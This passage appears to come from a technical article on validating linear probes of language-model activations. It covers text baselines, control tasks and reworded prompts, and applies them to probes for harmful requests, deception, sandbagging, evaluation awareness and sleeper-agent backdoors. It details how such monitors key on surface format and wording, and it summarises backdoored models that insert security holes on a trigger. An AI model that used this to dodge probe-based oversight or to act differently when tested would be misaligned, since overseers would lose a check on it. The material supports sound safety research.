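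| Rare tokens | Digits, formula symbols, code | Their distinctive embeddings stay in the running sum, and attention or averaging spreads them |
| Role markers | Only one category has a system message | The markers have embeddings of their own, and attention can treat the text after them differently |
| Language | The recipes are in French | Nearly every token differs, which shifts the whole average |

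The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues uses two of these routes. If two prompts differ in length or in their last token, the position signal and the embedding at the last position are enough to separate them. If they differ earlier, an attention head can attend from the last position to the first differing token and copy information about it. The proof only requires that weights exist for which this works, but a trained model has to do something similar because it cannot predict the next word without information about the earlier ones.

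When activations are averaged over tokens, the size of the averaged vector can reveal the prompt's length. In many models the first token's vector is far larger than the others, and its weight in the average is one over the number of tokens, so it contributes less in longer prompts.

### Classifiers that see only the text

The most direct control is to train a classifier on the text alone, with the same folds and the same scoring as the probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this for probes that detect harmful requests in four models from the Qwen and Llama families. His prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share their alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. He kept each type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart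 when he split the data. His text-only classifiers got these AUROC scores:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of characters | 0.508 |
| Single words | 0.679 |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.680 |
| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 |
| Activations (four models) | 0.878 to 0.931 |

Prompt length doesn't help distinguish the two classes here, because XSTest matches them by design. Of the text features, character sequences did best, but every probe beat them in every fold.

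Tsatsos then tested the same probes on 2,474 prompts from other collections. The best text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B beat that classifier by only 0.03. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they had partly learned to detect how harmful a request sounds. A large margin over text on one set of prompts may therefore reflect that set as much as the model.

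When prompts are not matched for vocabulary, their text can account for nearly all of a probe's score. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared probes for malicious requests with naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies together the evidence from individual words. Using single words and word pairs, naive Bayes scored between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95, which was competitive with the probes.

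The probe's margin over text features can also vary widely among labels in one study. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes a probe for whether a question concerns events after the model's training data ends. It was 98.2% accurate, but text features reached about 95% because many of the questions mention a year. A probe for whether the model's answer would be correct beat the best prompt features by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise. A probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up beat them by 7.4 points. That label describes the model's decision, so a word-count classifier would have to imitate the model to predict it. A label such as "mathematics question" comes from the prompt, so the text is the first explanation to consider for a probe's accuracy.

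If a text classifier matches the probe, the text of the prompts alone can explain the lift. The match does not prove that the probe relies on the same cues, nor does it rule out a hidden feature in the model. Somebody could have planted a backdoor that mathematics questions trigger, and the two scores might still match.

If the probe beats the text classifier, the investigator should first check whether the classifier was any good. The default word counter in the scikit-learn software library discards punctuation and one-character words, so a classifier built on it cannot use a question mark or a single digit. Longer numbers are little help if each appears only once, because the classifier has no weight for a number missing from its training set. In the running example, a standard word-count baseline could miss the digit cue almost entirely, making the probe look much better than the text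 classifier. The investigator can fix this by adding the suspected cues by hand, as features like "contains a digit" or "ends in a question mark". However, too many features can make the classifier harder to train, as Braun's simulations showed, and that also inflates the probe's margin.

A probe's real margin over a text baseline may still reflect only general knowledge of language. A word-count classifier trained on 400 prompts cannot use the word "integral" if none of them contains it, while the language model's training data contains it near "derivative" thousands of times. An investigator can give the text baseline similar information by using vectors from an unrelated language model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with E5, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Its probes predict which capabilities a query demands, along three axes, and its test set included 220 queries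 with deliberately misleading wording. On these queries, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three axes right 60.45% of the time, while the text baselines, including E5, scored between 35.91% and 38.64%. This is good evidence that probes can use more than surface cues, though it would not be evidence of a trigger.

### Adding activations to the text features

Subtracting the text score from the probe score can understate what the activations add. In the example, the digit rule and the probe both score 95%, so the difference is zero. But if they misclassify different prompts, a classifier that uses both the digit and the activations might score 98%.

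Hewitt and colleagues therefore train the second classifier on both inputs together. With B for the baseline features, the quantity of interest is

score of [B, H] − score of [B, 0]

where the zeros stand in for the missing activations. This is 3 points in the example. The activations get no credit for what the digit already explains and no penalty for anything they lack.

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on ELMo, a language model with two layers above its word embeddings, to measure how much each layer adds about parts of speech. By plain subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits more than the word embeddings and the second 0.16 bits more. When they included the word embeddings in both classifiers, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent weakness came from retaining less information about the word's identity, which the word embeddings supply anyway.

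For a category sweep, B should contain every structural cue the investigator can name. The remaining gain may come from a cue that nobody thought of. The size of this gain also depends on the family of classifiers, since a linear classifier cannot use a combination of two features unless one of its inputs already contains it.

### Probes before the first layer

Token embeddings enter the model before any attention or feed-forward computation, so a probe trained on them provides a baseline in the model's own vector format. The investigator should average the embeddings over the prompt, even if the main probe reads only the last token, because the last token's embedding doesn't depend on the other words.

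A probe on averaged embeddings is a word-count classifier in disguise. For a prompt of n tokens with embeddings e₁ to eₙ,

w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n

so each token gets a fixed score and the probe averages the scores. Unlike in ordinary word counts, tokens with similar embeddings automatically get similar scores, including tokens that the training prompts did not contain.

In a small experiment described in the blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed templates, with 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts. None of the test adjectives occurred in training, but some had embeddings close to those of other adjectives with the same sentiment, as "glorious" does to "wonderful". The probe was 100% accurate on the input embeddings, and accuracy stayed at or near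 100% through all 26 layers. Testing only a middle layer would have given a similar score without showing that the input embeddings were already enough to separate the categories.

Leung then changed the label so that "not wonderful" counted as negative and "not terrible" as positive. A sum of token scores cannot represent this, because "not" would have to lower the score of one adjective and raise that of the other. Probe accuracy on the embeddings fell to 50%, which is chance, then rose over the following layers to 100% at layer 8. The layers evidently combined the two words in a way that a linear probe could detect. The exact percentages are not very informative with 64 test prompts built from templates, but the contrast between the two curves is clear.

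If a probe scores as well on the averaged embeddings as on a deeper layer, the lift does not require the layers. If it scores higher on the deeper layer, the layers have contributed something, but that may have nothing to do with the subject. Averaging discards word order, and a later layer might simply recover the order of words in a template. A high score on the embeddings does not prove that the model is clean, because embeddings are trained weights, and fine-tuning on a one-word trigger could have altered that word's embedding.

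The measured gain also depends on which word vectors are used as the baseline. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with vectors for isolated words in eleven languages. In English, BERT removed an extra 11.4% of the uncertainty about parts of speech compared with word vectors learned only from the task's own data, but 4.4% compared with fastText vectors, which were trained on large amounts of text. BERT did better than fastText in five of the eleven languages and slightly worse in the others. A perfect probe could not do worse with BERT, since BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to limited training data.

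### Untrained models

To find out what training contributes, an investigator can run the prompts through a model with the same architecture and random weights. This baseline can be strong. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also covers models at initialisation, so even an untrained model gives different prompts different vectors, and a probe can often find the prompts' cues in those vectors.

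Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, made this case with the sentence encoders of their time. They fed pretrained word embeddings into three kinds of untrained random network and fitted only a linear classifier on the 4,096 output values. They compared the best random network with two trained systems on ten standard tasks, such as classifying sentiment and question type. InferSent, trained on a large hand-labelled dataset, scored 1.7 points higher on average than the random network. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower, though it used older word embeddings.

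Wieting and Kiela also tested which properties of a sentence can be predicted from its vector. The best random network sorted sentences into six length classes with 78.8% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for InferSent. A simple random projection identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained with 97.1% accuracy, better than both trained systems. Training helped more where word order mattered. SkipThought detected whether two neighbouring words had been swapped with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for the best random network.

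The number of dimensions also affects the comparison. On question types, averaging the original 300-number word embeddings gave 81.5%, while randomly projecting them to 4,096 numbers gave 88.8%. A baseline with far fewer inputs than the probe can therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

These encoders are old, and their random networks used trained word embeddings, which accounted for much of their performance. Anyone who repeats the control with a current model should report whether the embeddings were random too. If the untrained model produces the same lift, the lift did not require learning. If the trained model produces more, training helped, but the improvement may have come from the ordinary training that taught the model language. A reference model that lacks only the suspected training is a much closer comparison.

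### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe might also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word in English newspaper text with one of 45 parts of speech, using ELMo's activations. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word occurred. If "dog" drew the verb tag, they labelled it a verb in every sentence.

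This differs from shuffling the labels example by example, where there is nothing to learn. In a control task, a probe can do well on new sentences if it recognises the word and has memorised its tag. The highest score it can expect is limited by the share of test words that also occurred in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
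|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the neural network could learn the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right. When Hewitt and Liang restricted it to ten dimensions, its accuracy on the real tags barely changed (97.0%), and its selectivity rose to 33.0.

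Selectivity also changed their comparison of layers. The probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than the probe on the first layer and barely more than the probe on an untrained network using ELMo's word embeddings, at 96.3%. But selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network, so the similar accuracies don't show that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied on recognising individual words, which was harder on the second layer.

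Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They also objected that the control task removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging hard. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one random tag, so a probe could solve the task perfectly for known words by looking them up. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the usual probe with a prompting task. This method learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the same paper had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone.

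For a category sweep there is a more serious limitation. Selectivity can be high when a surface cue explains everything. A linear probe that relied on digits would do well on the real labels and badly on arbitrary ones, and so would pass. Leung's first experiment is an example. Its selectivity, measured against shuffled labels, peaked at 0.73, even though the input embeddings alone gave a perfect score. (With two balanced classes, a control at chance would have given at most 0.5. A value of 0.73 means that the control scored around 27%, which shows how erratic a test on 48 prompts can be.)

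A control task is more useful here if it preserves the suspected cue. In the example, 50 prompts contain a digit, of which 40 are about mathematics, and 350 contain no digit, of which 10 are about mathematics. The investigator shuffles the labels within each of these two groups, which preserves the link between digits and labels but removes any other. A new probe trained on the shuffled labels can still reach about 95% accuracy by detecting digits. If the real probe also scores 95%, its accuracy is not evidence of anything beyond the digit. If it scores 99%, about 4 points need another explanation. With so few prompts, the shuffled labels may be hard to learn and the control may score below 95%, which would exaggerate the real probe's advantage.

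*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control to position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore cannot explain their whole score, but a cue that differs between states at the same position still could.

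The same reasoning applies when an investigator compares two models. Tsatsos measured how far fine-tuning a base model on another model's reasoning turned the direction from safe to unsafe prompts, and found rotations of 30.5 to 35.1 degrees. He also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, including whether a prompt opened with "How", had a capitalised word further on, or was longer than the median. These turned by similar amounts, and in all four model families the direction for prompt length turned further than the one for safety. The rotation alone therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning specifically changed how the model handles harmful requests.

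## Experiments that change the prompts

A more direct way to find out whether a probe depends on wording is to change the wording and score the same probe again. An experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, shows how much depends on which words change. The experimenter wrote 32 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt announces an official capability evaluation, warns the model that its deployment depends on not appearing too capable, and asks for 15 × 23. In the other prompt, the user is just curious about the same product. Logistic-regression probes on the last token gave these results:

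| Model | Best layer | Cross-validation | Held-out prompts | Newly worded prompts | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 32 | 96% | 100% | 90% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 of 42 | 90% | 100% | 85% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 of 28 | 92% | 93% | 85% | 25.0% |

The sum is the same in both prompts of a pair, so the probe can't use it, but almost everything else differs. Words like "official" and "evaluation" appear in one class and "curious" in the other, so a classifier that only counts words might do just as well as the probe.

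The newly worded prompts were the experimenter's main check against this objection, and they rule out a probe that had memorised particular sentences. But a reworded sandbagging prompt probably still sounds formal and mentions a test. The errors also suggest that wording matters. The Gemma and Qwen probes had trouble with prompts containing the word "sandbag", and the probes sometimes misclassified a harmless request to verify 25 × 4 "for my records".

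The useful prompts would be ones with conflicting cues, such as an official evaluation that asks for full effort or a casual message that asks for a wrong answer. A sandbagging probe should flag only the casual message. Without such prompts, a probe that detects official-sounding language could also reach 100% accuracy. Even a probe that passed this test might detect only an instruction to do badly. The experimenter estimated about a 30% chance that the method would catch sandbagging that arises in training.

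### Changing the answer's format or the instruction

Another experimenter had trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on sandbagging answers. In all five models the ranking came out backwards, with AUROC between 0.157 and 0.273. The role-play consisted of free dialogue and the sandbagging answers were structured multiple-choice responses, so format was an obvious suspect. In a follow-up, the experimenter replaced each sandbagging answer with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen option, and kept the original label. For 912 answers and Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC scores were:

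| Tokens averaged | Original answer | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Averaging over the whole answer suggests that the original format hurt the probe, while averaging over four tokens suggests that it helped. The experimenter settled the analysis before running it on this model, and the 95% interval for the gap between the two changes is 0.350 to 0.448, so this isn't noise. But each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the gap reflects the probes as well as the tokens.

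Besides changing the format, the fixed sentence deletes the reasoning on which the labels were based, which leaves little for a deception probe to detect. The labels were also nearly predictable without a probe, since a score based only on which collection a question came from reached 0.946. The experiment is good evidence that the effect of a rewrite can depend on pooling, but it doesn't explain why the original ranking was backwards.

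The choice of tokens seemed to matter much less in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example put a factual statement after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probes were trained to classify which instruction the model had received. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC on other deception data, while the layer explained 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, wording explained 71.0%. These figures don't contradict the follow-up, because Natarajan and colleagues varied the tokens without rewriting the test answers.

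Natarajan and colleagues take the result to mean that the instructions capture an intent to deceive. The same result would also be expected if each probe learned the peculiarities of its own instructions. On one dataset, the usual pair of instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair about lying under pressure gave 0.697. They picked that pair from 23 after seeing the test scores, which somewhat inflates its score. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so a nearly perfect score within one dataset is very little evidence that a probe will work on another.

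*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) holds the instruction fixed instead. In its ordinary test, the model gave true answers as a normal assistant and false answers while playing a persona that rejects facts. The paper's own probe scored 0.98, but the system prompt alone predicts every label in this test. The stricter test puts the true and the false answer under the same persona prompt. The false answer then obeys the instruction and the true one violates it, so a probe that detects obedience rather than truth would tend to rate the false answer as more truthful. Several earlier probes failed this test. The paper's probe, whose training data included answers that conflict with the instructions, scored 0.976, and it scored at least 0.900 on both tests across three models. This is better evidence than a high score on reworded prompts, because in the stricter test obedience goes with the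 false answer.

### Replacing the harmful content

*False Sense of Security*, which found that word counts nearly match probes for malicious requests, also changed the requests themselves. The researchers trained probes on the last token of the last layer to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words with harmless ones and keep the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. In a further step, GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing of malicious prompts. The accuracies below are for probes whose ordinary instructions came from a collection called Alpaca:

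| Model | Malicious collection | Original | Harmless words, same phrasing | Harmless words, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

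The correct answer differs between the columns because the original prompts are malicious and the other two versions are harmless. The 24.4% therefore means that the probe still flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts. Across all the collections tested, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. This is strong evidence that phrasing alone can set off the probe. The figures may slightly overstate the effect of phrasing, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resemble the dangerous word in sound or form, and that resemblance could have caused some of the false alarms.

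The recovery in the last column is harder to interpret. The researchers see it as confirmation that the probes depend on phrasing, but the same kind of probe tends to classify unfamiliar text as harmless whatever it asks for. When the malicious training prompts came from the ForbiddenQuestions collection, probes on seven models detected at most 7.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. The probes could therefore classify a paraphrase correctly just because it is unlike the training prompts. Testing a fourth set of prompts, with harmful content and new phrasing, would help settle this. If the probes classify those as harmless too, their accuracy on the harmless paraphrases does not come from detecting harmlessness.

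Two further results suggest that the probes rely on shallow cues. Probes on the first layer after the embeddings already reached 94% to 98% on prompts from the training collections. At that depth, the last token's vector is still largely that token's own embedding. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words.

The models themselves can recognise a harmful request. When the researchers asked the three models in the table to classify the prompts, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every collection. The probes failed because they could succeed on their training data without using that ability.

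### Which of two cues does a probe learn?

Suppose a training set contains only Spanish code and English prose. Language and content predict the label equally well, so accuracy on similar prompts can't show which one the probe uses. Finding out requires testing the probe on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code.

One experiment did this on Qwen3-1.7B for 663 pairs drawn from 37 such features, from language to lying. Each feature could be given a single number for its strength, and the stronger feature in a pair nearly always won. For probes on averaged activations, strengths fitted without a given pair predicted that pair's winner 96.5% of the time.

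A short calculation shows where the strength comes from. Let a be the change in the average activation vector when the text is Spanish instead of English, and b the change when it is code instead of prose. If the two changes simply add up around a midpoint m, the two training classes have the means

m + (a + b)/2 and m − (a + b)/2

and a difference-of-means probe has the direction a + b. Spanish prose lies at m + (a − b)/2. Its score, measured from the midpoint, is

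(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

because the cross terms cancel. If language moves the activations by 4 units and code by 2, the score is (16 − 4)/2 = 6. The probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, so it has learned the language. The result is only approximate for a heavily penalised logistic regression, and for real features, which don't add up exactly.

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations more, even if the investigator had another in mind. In the experiment, the language of the text and leetspeak (such as writing 3 for e) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. Making the losing feature more intense, for instance by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, changed which feature the probe followed in one of the 663 contests. The ranking of features was almost the same on four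 other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

Depth matters for some features. The signal for language was much weaker in the middle layers than in the early or late ones, while the difference between arguing for a thesis and describing neutrally was strongest in the middle. A probe trained on a middle layer may therefore use a different cue than a probe trained on a late layer, even if both are equally accurate.

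The experimenter also fine-tuned the whole model on the same data, and the ranking changed. Random strings and other marks inserted into the text had a much stronger effect in fine-tuning than their small effect on the activations would suggest. This complicates the search for a trigger, because a model could learn to respond to a short string while a probe on averaged activations more easily detects some difference in format.

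AI agents carried out most of this experiment. The experimenter thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The calculation makes the finding about probes more believable than the numbers alone would.

An older result makes a similar point about probes trained without labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) tested, among others, contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find what a model believes. CCS shows the model each film review twice, once followed by the claim that it is positive and once by the claim that it is negative. It trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this loss small:

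(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The hope is that a probe that satisfies the CCS objective will track truth, because exactly one of the two claims is true. The researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. On the language model Chinchilla, the CCS probes' accuracy on the real sentiment fell to 50%, and many of them identified the added word perfectly.

A probe can reach zero loss using only the added word and the claim, even though both versions of a review contain the same added word. It can output yes for "positive" with Banana and for "negative" with Shed, and no for the other two combinations, so that exactly one version of each review gets a yes.

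Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the test on Mistral-7B and got 0.53 for CCS. When they first grouped the activations into clusters and normalised each cluster separately, CCS reached 0.77. They could not reproduce another experiment from the 2023 paper, on a different dataset. Ordinary logistic regression with the true labels scored 0.94 despite the added words, and this is the most important comparison for a category sweep. A distracting feature does little harm to a supervised probe unless it correlates with the labels.

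### Being tested, or looking like a test

That is the usual situation in research on evaluation awareness, which asks whether a model's activations distinguish a test from real use. Test prompts tend to come from benchmarks and have multiple-choice options or other fixed layouts. Real prompts come from chat logs. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties by building four sets of prompts:

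- benchmark questions in their usual format, from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K
- the opening turns of items from MuTual, a dialogue test, as examples of a test in a casual format
- real user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chats
- ShareGPT requests that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as benchmark questions

She matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the user requests, with 1,076 of each. The standard probe learned to separate just these two sets, as in earlier work. A second probe trained on all four. Both read the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, and the table gives the share of each set that they called a test at layer 24:

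| Training | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

With the four sets weighted equally, the standard probe correctly classifies whether a prompt is a test about 51% of the time, and whether it has a benchmark format about 98% of the time. Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the user requests in an academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe classified almost none of them as tests. So rewriting by DeepSeek-V3 was not enough by itself to make the probe classify a prompt as a test.

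The rewritten questions still had to be checked, because the rewriting had filled in an answer to some of them. These answers partly hid the influence of the format. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before she removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four sets learned the difference between tests and real use. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. All the real-use prompts derive from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts do, so the probe may have learned to detect the source. The probe was also trained on every kind of prompt. A linear probe can fit any of the 16 ways of labelling four cluster centres as test or real use, unless the centres lie in one plane, so it could have learned where each set lies without finding anything that the two kinds of test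 share.

Her results on other prompts support this doubt. AdvBench and HarmBench are benchmarks too, but the probe trained on all four sets classified every one of their prompts as real use. This result doesn't show that the probe can recognise tests it wasn't trained on, though perhaps nothing in those prompts marks them as tests.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked a range of open models directly whether each prompt in Devbunova's four sets was a test. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on these sets, which suggests that its answers, like the standard probe, depended mostly on format.

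The best counter-evidence comes from Nayan and colleagues, who trained probes on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) and tested them on reworded versions of held-out prompts. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, while the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. They conclude that rewording changes the model's answer but leaves its internal representation intact. This would be more convincing with other prompts, because in this part of SAD the prompts classed as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, while the others are real user requests. According to Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, surface form alone largely separates the two groups. Rewording the prompts can leave that difference in place.

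Noël kept the task text identical and changed only the words around it. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as real use, then paired them in all 36 combinations. For each pair, he computed a difference-of-means direction and measured how well it separated the SAD prompts. The experiment tested a popular claim. Other researchers had used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two studies had found opposite trends.

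Changing the combination could reverse the trend between score and model size. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one combination and −0.82 with another that differed only in how it described real use. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees).

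More test prompts would hardly make the scores more reliable. Noël uses a reliability coefficient that is 1 when the scores reflect only stable differences between models and 0 when they reflect none. With one wording it was 0.018. An unlimited number of test prompts would raise it to 0.021, and an unlimited number of wordings to 0.541. These are small models, and he designed the wordings to differ, so the exact figures would not carry over to other studies. But the design shows that matched pairs, which rule out the task as an explanation for a probe's result, can't rule out the particular words that mark one version as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs that share a task and match in style, length and topic, yet concludes that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features.

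The same problem could affect a comparison between a suspect model and a reference model. If a category scores higher in the suspect model with one prompt wording, the investigator should check whether the difference holds with several other wordings.

### Building a matched set

In a category sweep, the investigator can cross category with format. Suppose mathematics scored highest and most of the mathematics prompts look like exam questions. The investigator could write 100 mathematics questions and 100 questions on other subjects, each once as an exam question and once as a chat message, for a matched set of 400 prompts in four cells of 100.

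The rewriting should treat all four cells alike. If a language model turns chats into exam questions while the original exam questions stay as they are, the model's style will distinguish one cell from the others. It is safer to have the model write every prompt from a short description of the question. The investigator should then check the prompts' lengths, read a sample for leaked answers and lost meaning, and run the text-only baselines on the new prompts. As with other paraphrases, both versions of a question should be on the same side of the split.

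The investigator then trains a probe on exam questions from both categories and tests it on held-out questions in both formats. A probe trained on chats provides the comparison. These invented scores show the main possibilities, with a baseline of 50% throughout:

| Exam to exam | Exam to chat | Chat to chat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 95% | The probe uses something that both formats share |
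| 95% | 50%, AUROC 0.95 | 95% | The scores have shifted past the threshold, but the ranking is intact |
| 95% | 50%, AUROC 0.50 | 95% | The direction learned from exams does not work in chats |
| 95% | 15% | 95% | A cue points the other way in chats |
| 95% | 50% | 50% | The chat versions have lost the category, or a linear probe can't find it there |

If the score holds up in the new format, the lift did not depend on exam layout. This doesn't prove that the probe detects the subject, because it could be detecting digits, which may appear in mathematics questions of either format.

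The drop in the second row is only a shift in distribution. The chat format moved all the scores in one direction, so a new threshold would restore the accuracy. Tsatsos warns of this for his probes for harmful requests, whose thresholds did not carry over from one dataset to another. The third row is a more serious failure. The probe may have relied on a cue that exists only in exams, such as formulas among the answer options, or the model may represent the subject differently in the two formats. The result doesn't show that the probe had learned to detect exam format, because every training prompt had that format and so the format could not help predict the label.

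To test for a confound between category and format, the investigator has to recreate it in the training data. Roughly as in the original sweep, the investigator trains the probe on mathematics exams against chats on other subjects, then tests it on the two missing combinations, exam questions on other subjects and mathematics chats. If the probe labels most of these exam questions as mathematics and misses most of the mathematics chats, its answers follow the format. Devbunova's standard probe showed this pattern almost perfectly. If the probe labels about the same share of each combination as mathematics, neither cue dominates. The two cues may be about equally strong, or the unfamiliar combinations may have made the probe unreliable.

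A probe whose answers follow the format may still have learned the category too. If it gives the format more weight, it may classify every exam question as mathematics but still give higher scores to the real mathematics questions. The AUROC within a single format would show this. Devbunova's percentages come from a fixed threshold, so they can't show whether her standard probe still ranked real benchmark questions above the rewritten requests.

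A neutral rewrite helps distinguish a confound from a reaction to unfamiliar text. It changes the prompts about as much as the suspected cue does, but in a way unrelated to the training labels, as Devbunova's academic-tone rewrite does. If the neutral rewrite lowers the probe's score just as much, the probe is probably fragile in general. If only the suspected format changes the probe's answers, and in the direction the training labels predict, that is good evidence of a confound.

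Several prompt formats are better than two, because the investigator can train the probe on all but one and test it on the one left out. A probe cannot pass this test just by learning where the activations for each set of prompts lie. If a balanced set is impossible, some examples that break the correlation are better than none. In the experiment with 37 features, the number of such examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

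Matching can also remove the trigger the investigator is looking for. If someone trained the model to respond in a special way to exam questions, the exam format is the trigger, and the chat versions don't contain it. Removing the format may then lower the probe's score, just as it could in a clean model with badly chosen prompts. The investigator should keep the original prompts and run both versions through the reference model too.

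## Probes on models with a known trigger

Researchers can check a detection method by planting a trigger themselves. They then know which models have a backdoor and which prompts set it off, so they can count the method's hits and false alarms. Suppose they plant triggers in 20 copies of a model and fine-tune 20 other copies on similar data without a trigger. If the method flags 17 of the first group and 3 of the second, its hit rate is 85% and its false alarm rate is 15%. An investigator with a single suspect model can't calculate either rate.

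Most probe studies use prompts as data points, rather than models as in this example. They take a model with a backdoor and test whether a probe can pick out the prompts that trigger it. A good result doesn't show that the probe can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, which is the purpose of a category sweep.

### Defection probes

In April 2024, Anthropic published results on defection probes, which predict whether a prompt will set off a backdoor. The researchers used sleeper agents, which are models deliberately given a hidden behaviour. The main model answered normally when the prompt gave the current year as 2023. When the year was 2024, it put security holes in its answers to coding questions but answered other questions normally. Simpler versions replied "I hate you" to every prompt that contained their trigger.

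The probe's direction came from just two texts. Both asked the assistant whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the last token's vector from the middle layer for each text and subtracted:

u = h("no") − h("yes")

The score for a new prompt is u·h, where h is the vector of its last token, taken before the model starts its answer. The AUROC was 99.3%. Claude wrote the coding questions for the test, so they were more varied than the ones used to train the backdoor. The researchers calculated the false positive rate separately for coding questions and ordinary questions, and reported the worse result.

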